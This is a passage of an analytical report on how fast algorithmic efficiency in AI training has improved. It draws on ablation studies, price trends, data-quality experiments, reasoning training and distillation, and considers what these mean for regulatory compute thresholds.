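Newer models have probably had more training aimed at the tests. Nobody could train GPT-4 for a benchmark that didn't exist yet, and Scher says almost nobody was training models to use software tools two years before he wrote, though the index gives that skill considerable weight. He accepts that this is unfair to older models, but argues that the newer tests are closer to what people now use AI for, so they are a reasonable guide to the computing power needed to match today's models on today's tasks.

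That defence is weaker for a fixed danger, such as helping someone make a pathogen, because training aimed at mathematics and coding tests may do little to improve a model's ability to actually help. According to the essay from Epoch AI, the resulting correction should be small because models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks, but the essay gives no figure.

Test questions and answers can also leak into training data by accident. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked for signs of this while building a price index that adjusts for how capable models are. Zhu's capability scale uses ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Nine of them could be tested with one check, and six showed a pattern consistent with leaked questions. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged (correlation 0.998). But under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments,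 removing them roughly halved the contribution of rising capability to the fall in prices.

This is a bigger worry for the regressions in the previous section than for Scher's lines, because the regressions use the distances between models' capabilities, while a line depends only on which models passed a given level. But some lines have as few as two or three record-setters, so moving one across the boundary could change the answer a lot.

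### Similar compute, five years apart

Another approach is to compare two models trained years apart with about the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's essay compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule. According to *gpt oss 20b*, a technical summary of the newer model, training it took about 210,000 H100-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that is 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

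The newer model, gpt-oss-20b, does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects. Epoch AI used the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models to estimate how MMLU performance rises with pretraining compute, and so how much more compute the older approach would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 2 to 5 a year, which compounds to a saving of somewhere between 36-fold and 4,000-fold over the five years and two months between the two models.

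A five-year gap avoids the absurd results that come from annualising a few weeks, but the comparison still has biases. The GPT models used as the yardstick also improved in their methods over time, which makes the estimated rate too low, as it did in the regression on all models. The timing of MMLU biases the rate upward. The test came out a few months after GPT-3, so OpenAI could not have prepared the model for it, whereas developers in 2025 had known the test for years.

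This result need not contradict Scher's median of 16. His lines cover a later period, follow whichever developer was most efficient at each moment, and include the quick savings available to anyone matching an inefficient training run. At a sustained rate of 16 a year, the computing power needed would have fallen more than a millionfold over those five years.

### What prices add

Prices are much easier to find than training compute, since companies publish what they charge per token. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of running the whole test. They estimated how quickly that cost fell for a given score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

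On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90 per cent interval 2.4 to 11.5). On competition mathematics it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (5.3 to 25.9). Some of the fall came from companies cutting their profit margins, so the researchers repeated the calculation for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. For these models, the cost fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on science and 4.7 on mathematics. Removing the fall in hardware costs, assumed to be 30 per cent a year, left factors of 3.2 and 3.3.

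Gundlach and colleagues measured the efficiency of running models, so their figure of 3 does not directly confirm the standard estimate for training, although the two are similar. Their figure also depends on the choice of models. When they included every open-weight model, the cost of reaching a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year before the hardware adjustment, and the uncertainty interval included no fall at all. Rates also varied by capability level, from a factor of 1.7 a year for the lowest scores on the science test to 31 for the highest.

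Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In their most striking example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond in early 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

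The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a level, by a factor of about 75 a year, and slows to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors bring the price down. To that extent, the early drop is a fall in profits and is weak evidence of how much computation the task needs.

Zhu's index, which covers the whole market, gives very different results. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, or a factor of 1.7. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task. Epoch AI follows the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu's index averages across models on sale, including many that are poor value. Epoch AI's measure would be more relevant to a group looking for the cheapest route to a capability.

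Neither measure gives the compute needed for training. The arithmetic a finished model does for each token depends on its size, not on how much data it was trained on, so a developer can reduce the compute needed to run a model by making it smaller and training it on more data. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b took about the same compute to train, but OpenAI's *gpt oss* lists only 3.6 billion active parameters per token for the newer model, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The newer model therefore needs about a forty-ninth of the arithmetic for each token.

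Training compute and the cost of running a model can move in opposite directions. The newer Qwen model in Scher's comparison took an eleventh of the older one's training compute, but it reasons at length before answering and used about 60 million tokens on the index, against 8.5 million for the older one. At the prices Scher considered most representative, running the tests cost about $38 with the newer model, roughly eleven times the $3.40 it cost with the older one.

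## Experiments that retrain old and new designs side by side

The estimates so far rely on records in which better methods nearly always arrived together with more compute and different data. Researchers can separate these effects with an ablation, in which they replace one improvement in a working design with whatever people used before it, then retrain the model. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in the result must come from that improvement. If the version without it needs 1.4 times as much training compute to reach the same loss, the improvement reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.4.

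Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used this method to find out where the gains in language models came from. Gundlach and Lynch, who led the price study in the previous section, both worked on it. The team started from the 22,000-fold gain implied by the standard threefold-a-year estimate, which they date to between 2012 and 2023. Their ablations accounted for a factor of less than 10. According to published research, improvements they hadn't tested contributed another factor of less than 10, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

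### Small gains in small models

The ablations used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. For each change, the team retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They then compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Part of the design | Older choice | Newer choice | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, applied inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
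| Position encoding, which represents word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Placement of normalisation, which rescales signals | After each block | Before each block | 1.87× |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | under 1.05× |
| Optimiser, which turns errors into parameter changes | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |

Even these modest gains add up to less than the separate results suggest. The team also built a "Retro" transformer with four of the newer choices reversed. Multiplying the separate results predicted that it would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The parts of a design suit one another, so removing one hurts performance more than adding it originally helped. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it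 would run worse than it did in a Model T. They also found that papers proposing a new method tend to report larger gains for it than later papers do.

The improvements taken from other research were similarly modest. The team credits mixture-of-experts designs with at most a twofold improvement. A poor tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, can raise training costs by 68 per cent, but the team left this effect out of the total because the evidence was too uncertain.

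### How a steeper line multiplies the gain

The team found some of the missing gains when it trained models of different sizes. It compared transformers with the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In a later revision of the paper, the two figures are 7.9 and 29.

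The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates as compute grows. For each, the team fitted:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could remove. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the loss above 1.9 falls in a straight line as compute grows, and α sets how steep the line is. The revised paper gives an α of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

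This small difference in α has a large effect, because halving the removable loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or about 1,700 times as much for the transformer and 31,000 times for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 18-fold each time the removable loss halves, so the transformer is a scale-dependent innovation.

Most of the other changes had no such effect. The Retro transformer's α was 0.089, very close to the modern transformer's, and changing the optimiser made little difference to the slope.

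### Dividing compute between size and data

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide extra compute between model size and training data. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that gave the 6ND rule recommended spending most of it on size. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla paper of 2022 found that both should grow about equally, or roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. GPT-3 had fewer than 2 training tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla recommendation is about 20.

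Gundlach and colleagues calculated, without retraining any models, how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice, assuming that the Chinchilla equation is right. By their formula, following Chinchilla instead reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, 7 for 10²³ and, if the formula holds that far, 130 for 10²⁶. The mistake wasted little compute in small runs, which helps explain why researchers took two years to find it.

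Gundlach and colleagues then estimated the total gain at the compute levels of leading models. Their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML accounts for a gain of 6,930 times by 2023, but the revised paper lowers this to 3,360, which is a factor of 2.1 per year over 11 years. Replacing the LSTM contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction contributes 3.7, which leaves about 2.6 for everything else.

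The standard estimate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older design it uses as a baseline. Suppose developers had adopted the transformer in 2017 and then invented nothing else, but kept building larger models. Their advantage over LSTMs would have grown every year, even though their algorithms had not changed since 2017. In the team's example, the same series of models improves by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs and not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

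### What a small cluster gets

If most gains appear only in large runs, a developer with little compute gets much less than the headline rate. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that the gain for runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP was 155 times between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58 times a year. Most of that gain comes from the switch to transformers. After the switch, from 2019 to 2023, the experiments predict a total gain of only 2.85 times, or 1.3 times a year. At that rate, a run that needs 29,000 H100s today would still need about 13,000 in three years, compared with about 1,100 if the gain were 3 times a year.

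*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a cap on the size of training runs would work better than people had thought, because the usual threefold rate overstates how quickly developers could get around it. There would then be less need to ban research on algorithms as well. Forethought also expects scale-dependent methods to be easier to discover with more compute, because their advantage would be large enough to notice even in a badly made first version.

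This is encouraging for detection, but a run that an inspector would consider small can be far larger than the small runs in these experiments. One H100 can do 10¹⁸ FLOP in about 42 minutes. In 100 days, 29 H100s could do 10²³ FLOP, which is about as far as the team extrapolates. A group too small for a monitoring scheme to notice can therefore already get nearly all the benefit of the transformer and a good part of the Chinchilla correction.

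The saving also depends on the performance a group wants to match, not on how many chips it has. If someone invented a design that improved faster with scale than the transformer does, the saving would be greatest for the most capable models. The compute needed to match one of today's frontier models could then suddenly fall by a large factor, even if the new design had looked unremarkable in small tests. A compute threshold might therefore work for years and then abruptly stop working.

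### Five orders of magnitude

These results come from experiments that took three days on eight V100s, an older NVIDIA chip. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho points out that the experiments ran from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and to less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. The team extended the fitted lines to 10²³. Gains may depend on scale in one range of compute but not in another, so Ho is reluctant to rely heavily on this one paper.

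Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the slopes. When they made the difference between the LSTM's and transformer's slopes 25 per cent larger or smaller, holding the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. A cruder test, which also varied the losses within their measured range, gave gains from 17 to 2.16 million times. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain either way, so the finding about where progress came from is more robust than the estimate of the total.

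This study's main weakness is that it fits scaling laws to models that are too small, which later research found was part of the reason for Kaplan's mistake. The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better training recipe for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The team cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 by turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training.

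Other evidence suggests that the study understates how much efficiency gains depend on scale. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two papers that found much larger gains over ordinary transformers, 7 times at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Their estimates differ widely, but both papers found that the gain grows with compute.

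### Better data

Ho also criticises the study for leaving out post-training and for not testing better data. Data may be the bigger omission. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data, and Epoch AI's essay describes this argument as the best case for that view. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter heavily, choose the mix of sources carefully and generate synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend billions of dollars on data; Surge AI, one supplier, had annual revenue of more than $1 billion. Ho adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain through scale-dependent methods alone.

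Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, made of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered for quality. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

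At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over six years (1.51 a year), and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 a year). Using both reduced it by a factor of about 15 (1.57 a year), about a third of the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give. Adding the gain from data to someone else's estimate of algorithmic progress would therefore count some of the progress twice.

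The result supports Millidge for small models, but the models tested were very small. The largest runs would take a single H100 about seven hours. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a paper that finds that, with enough compute, not filtering works best.

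If that is right, filtering helps small developers more than large ones, whereas transformers help large developers more. The gain is also easy to get, since anyone can download the public collections. It could therefore be a mistake to base a monitoring scheme on the assumption that small groups benefit less from progress in general.

But better data can explain little of the original 22,000-fold estimate. That estimate was based on how well models predicted Wikipedia articles and other fixed text, and cleaner training data improves such predictions only slightly. It raises benchmark scores much more, which may partly explain why estimates based on benchmarks are higher.

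### Byrnes's five kinds of change

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tried to sort the whole total into types of change. Steven Byrnes has never trained a language model and says he wrote the post quickly, but it drew detailed replies from people who know the subject well. He proposes five categories:

- Changes to the learning algorithm itself. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks these have probably given less than 10 times since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.
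- Methods that let models handle long texts. He considers them important but can't put a number on them.
- Optimisations for particular hardware. These can save a great deal of time at first, but a chip can't run at more than 100 per cent of its maximum speed.
- Better data, including text written by experts and by other models.
- Changes such as training a model on human feedback, which he thinks don't fit on a scale of efficiency.

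Byrnes checked the scheme against nanochat, a small project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost about $73 seven years later, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, optimisations for 2.5 and better data for 8. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, by a combined factor of 40, or 1.7 per year. The split is a guess chosen to fit the total, so it shows little more than that his account is possible.

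One commenter objected that the ablations tested six innovations when the field had produced more than 40, and listed those used in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. The commenter thought one of them, an optimiser called Muon, was worth about a factor of 2 by itself. A member of the MIT team replied that their study covered only 2012 to mid-2023 and that they regard several later methods as important. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it leaves open whether progress has been faster after mid-2023.

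The same commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two families of models from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The published methods didn't obviously explain the difference. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Neither could rule out the other's explanation, because nobody had retrained Gopher's design on the other models' data.

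Another reply questioned whether Byrnes should have left post-training out of the efficiency count. If training on human feedback or on problems with checkable answers lets a small model match a larger one, it has reduced the compute needed for that capability. For detection, post-training should be counted this way, and Byrnes's total is too low because it excludes it.

Another objection to the explanation of the 22,000-fold figure is that the original dataset includes many models from after 2018, of different dates and sizes. A regression should in principle show whether the later models did better with the same compute. The commenter who raised this accepted that compute and date rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy.

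### Racing to train a small model

Public contests are another kind of experiment, in which many people look for improvements and publish every success. In the best known, the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight H100s to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The winner is whoever takes the least time to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text.

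The NanoGPT speedrun record started at 45 minutes in 2024, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025). It was down to 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. In October 2026, Brunborg cut it from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by retrieving n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens, and giving them to the model as hints (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026). That was about a sixfold speedup, compared with about 4.5-fold from all the other improvements since January 2025 combined.

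Going from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds is a 400-fold gain. That averages about 12 times a year since the contest began, or about 2.2 times a year since GPT-2's release in 2019. Gundlach also measured from GPT-2's release, but did so when the total gain was about 30-fold, and got 1.6 times a year. He estimated that nearly all of that gain came from doing fewer operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 from running them faster.

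That figure almost exactly matches two others in this section, 1.58 times a year from the LSTM and transformer experiments and 1.57 from Patel and Han. The agreement means less than it seems to, because the three figures cover different improvements. The LSTM and transformer figure includes the switch to transformers but excludes better data. Patel and Han's includes better data but starts after the switch, and the speedrun figure excludes both. Brunborg's record has since raised the speedrun figure, so the match is no longer as close.

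The contest measures progress at one small scale because the model size and target loss hardly change. Contestants can win with adjustments that suit only this model, these chips and this training text. Brunborg's list of past records includes a 4.8 per cent gain from changing one setting from 30 to 15, and a 2.4 per cent gain from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said some of the innovations are unlikely to work at larger scale.

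Some of the contest's methods also work on larger models. The contest has a second track for a model of about 350 million parameters, where most of the gains came from reusing methods developed for the smaller model. Gundlach found similar but slightly smaller improvements in a test with 1.5 billion parameters. Muon, which contestants adopted early, became the basis of the optimiser for Kimi K2, a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

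## Reasoning training, distillation and longer running time

Nearly all of these experiments stopped at pretraining, but since 2024 developers have got much of their improvement from training models to reason through problems, copying abilities from stronger models and letting finished models work longer on each answer. These methods can make a model far more capable while adding little to the FLOP count of its final training run.

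### Practising on problems with checkable answers

Reasoning training starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions with known solutions or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, writing out its working before each answer. A program marks the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards rather than by imitating examples.

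When its reasoning training began, DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved 10 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard maths competition for American school students. After 8,000 training steps it solved 71 per cent. According to an essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, this training used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, probably started from GPT-4o, and its reasoning training probably added less than 10 per cent to GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. The same essay estimates that spending the extra compute on more pretraining would have changed these scores very little.

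Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. As in the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, the estimate is based on how the scores of OpenAI's GPT models rise with pretraining compute. A similar comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a gain of about 10 times, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100. At the standard rate of 3 times a year, a tenfold gain takes about two years.

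Some of this gain comes from longer thinking rather than training, because reasoning models write much more before they answer. Ho and Berg separated the two effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can work with or without "extended thinking", and found a roughly even split. For a tenfold gain, that means about threefold from each, since the effects multiply. This may overstate training's share, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor.

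The gains also vary a lot between tasks. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about 10 per cent of the benchmarks they looked at. Reasoning models were barely better at writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken. Scores on most of the other benchmarks rose by more than 5 percentage points, but benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning training works best on tasks with such answers.

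This makes it hard to say how much reasoning training improves a particular dangerous ability. A program can check whether an attack on a computer system worked, so hacking ability may improve as quickly as maths ability. Checking whether advice would help a novice in a laboratory is slow and expensive, so the gain there could be much smaller.

### Similar pretraining, very different ability

Figures that the developers released in late 2026 support the idea that much of the improvement came after pretraining. Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. These scores are from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On Epoch AI's own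 version, the first GPT-4 scores 126, and GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166 (Epoch AI, *AI software progress*). The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is therefore more than half as large as the gap between models released three and a half years apart.

GPT-4.5 shows this even more clearly. It was larger than GPT-4o, and its loss of about 0.876 was well below o3's 0.902, but it scored only 137. These figures appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of an article by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The summary also gives nearly identical losses for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which supports Ho and Berg's assumption that the newer model was mostly the older one with reasoning training.

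OpenAI measured these losses on a small set of text from its own code, so they are a narrow test of pretraining. They also don't measure how much compute was used to train each model. If o3 started from a newer base model that OpenAI had trained more efficiently, as Ho and Berg thought possible, the two models could have the same loss but quite different FLOP counts.

### The cheap stage may be over

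Early reasoning training used little compute partly because developers had only just started to scale it up. According to the essay from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, its compute grew about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew 4- to 5-fold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at a tenth of pretraining compute would catch up in about four to seven months.

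Reasoning training can't keep growing this fast, because it would soon need all the chips a developer has. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projected that it would reach that limit perhaps within a year, and that its growth would then slow to about 4-fold a year, the same rate as training compute in general. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic claimed in early 2025 that they couldn't keep up their pace for more than one or two years. Most of that time has now passed, but developers publish too little about post-training for Epoch AI to work out a trend. Outsiders can't say with confidence whether the latest models used more compute for reasoning training than for pretraining.

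The tenfold gain in value from a few per cent more compute may therefore be a one-off. A small developer can still get that gain by adding reasoning training to an ordinary model, with little extra compute. Improving on today's best reasoning models could take far more compute, and there is little evidence that another tenfold gain will follow every two years.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning training is the obvious explanation, although the speed-up seems to have started several months before o1 came out. That doesn't rule the explanation out, because dates estimated from so few models are imprecise.

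### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In the original method, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Ordinary text contains only the word its writer chose, but the teacher's probabilities also indicate which other words would have fitted and how well, so the student learns more from each token. Many people now also use "distillation" for training on text that a stronger model has written, which a developer can do just by sending that model questions.

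DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute. On the usual count, which leaves out BERT's own training, this is a 33-fold saving. Including that training brings the total to about 103 per cent of BERT's training compute, plus whatever BERT used to produce the outputs DistilBERT learned from.

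Training the student on the teacher's text can account for a tiny part of the total compute. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models using about 4 billion tokens of text, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Training a 32-billion-parameter student on one pass through that text takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND rule, or about 22 days on a single H100. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so generating the text took at least 2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹), or 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 3,000 times as much as those two steps together. The total also includes the compute Alibaba had already used to pretrain the student.

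How much the students learned depended on their size:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

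The smallest student kept most of R1's performance on MATH but lost more than half of it on the other two tests, so MATH alone would overstate how much of R1's ability it kept. Ho, who also wrote this essay, would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

Distillation alone can't make a student model better than its teacher, because even a perfect copy would only be equally good. To go further, the developer has to add something else, such as reasoning training in which a program checks which answers are right. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably have to do much of that training itself.

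### What it does for developers with less compute

Ho used this evidence to ask whether Chinese companies and developers of open models can keep up with competitors that have ten times their compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Smaller companies don't obviously have an advantage in inventing better methods, since larger competitors can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying methods helps both sides, because large companies also read the research that small ones publish.

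Distillation mainly helps developers who are behind, because a company with no stronger model to learn from gains little from it. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that it lets a developer come close to the broad abilities of the best models with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which did better than other open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats that sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed in that case. He concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. They can still follow fairly closely, as Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

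The saving can be much larger for a narrow skill. Ho estimates that the models distilled from R1 reached their MATH scores with at least hundreds of times less pretraining compute than ordinary training would have needed. On GPQA Diamond the saving was only several-fold. This matters for detection because a dangerous capability could be narrow too. An obstacle to distilling one is that a teacher model with good safeguards will refuse to write the relevant text, and its developer can restrict who uses it.

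Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of training on Claude's outputs. It isn't clear how much this helped. In July 2026 Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that copying from American models contributed relatively little, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training tasks. It bases this judgement on the model's quality, without inside knowledge of its training data. If this is right, developers would keep catching up fairly quickly even without a stronger model to copy.

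### Spending more on each answer

A developer can improve a model's results without further training by letting it reason for longer on each answer, or make many attempts and choose the best. Developers can also connect the model to software that lets it search the web or run programs. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a general model much better at programming by giving it access to tools.

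The gains from extra running compute vary widely. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a test of adapting to unfamiliar tasks. With 172 times as much compute it scored 87.5 per cent, roughly halving its failures, according to an announcement by the test's creator, François Chollet, reproduced in Willison (2024). Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more relative to the extra compute it used. On Ho and Berg's figures, extended thinking made its answers 10 to 20 times longer and helped about as much as tripling its training compute.

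That trade saves compute overall only if the model generates few enough answers. Suppose a developer can cut a 10²⁶ FLOP training run by two-thirds by making answers 15 times longer. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so lengthening an answer from 1,000 tokens to 15,000 uses an extra 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The longer answers cancel out the saving after about 24 billion answers, or only 24 each for a billion users.

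A small group that wants a million answers would need 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP for the extra length, or about 80 H100-days if the chips run as efficiently as in training. It would save more than 20,000 times that much computing in training. Longer running time is therefore most useful to someone with few chips and a small number of hard questions, who is also the kind of user a monitoring scheme is least likely to notice.

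A developer would still need many chips if the danger comes from running a model on a large scale. Some scenarios assume that a developer could use its training cluster to run hundreds of millions of copies of a human-level AI. justjoshinyou13, a data analyst at Epoch AI, argues that this becomes much less plausible if the first such systems are as expensive to run as o3 at its highest setting, which cost about $3,000 a task. A government that missed the training of a dangerous model might then detect its deployment. The opportunity may be short, though, because the price of a fixed level of performance has been falling quickly.

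It is also uncertain how far the industry will shift its chips from training to use. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* expects no fundamental change in the balance, because earlier innovations didn't cause one. Longer reasoning also can't replace everything that comes from a large training run. Ho notes that OpenAI's small "mini" models often do worse on questions that depend on recalling a lot of knowledge.

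### What reaches the FLOP count

The standard count adds pretraining and post-training compute. If a model needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, reasoning training like o1's would bring its count to at most 2.2 × 10²⁵. But on maths and science tests, with longer thinking, it might match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If another developer distilled it with a fifth of the compute, the copy's count would be 4 × 10²⁴. Running either model for longer would add nothing to its count.

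Counting the teacher's compute would help, but if ten students learn from one teacher, a regulator has to decide whether each counts the full amount or a tenth of it. A developer that trains on a competitor's outputs may also not know how much compute the competitor used. Synthetic data causes the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model.

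Leaving post-training out would be worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of a proposed limit on pretraining loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that such a limit would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining FLOP would create the same incentive.

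The essay from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argues that regulators can't solve these problems just by lowering a threshold every year, as they could if only pretraining were becoming more efficient. A FLOP of reasoning training may raise capability far more than a FLOP of pretraining, and the difference changes as developers scale up reasoning training. Total training compute will become a worse guide to capability if returns to reasoning training stay high, but it could become a better guide again if those returns fall as the stage grows, because developers would then have to spend heavily to stay ahead.

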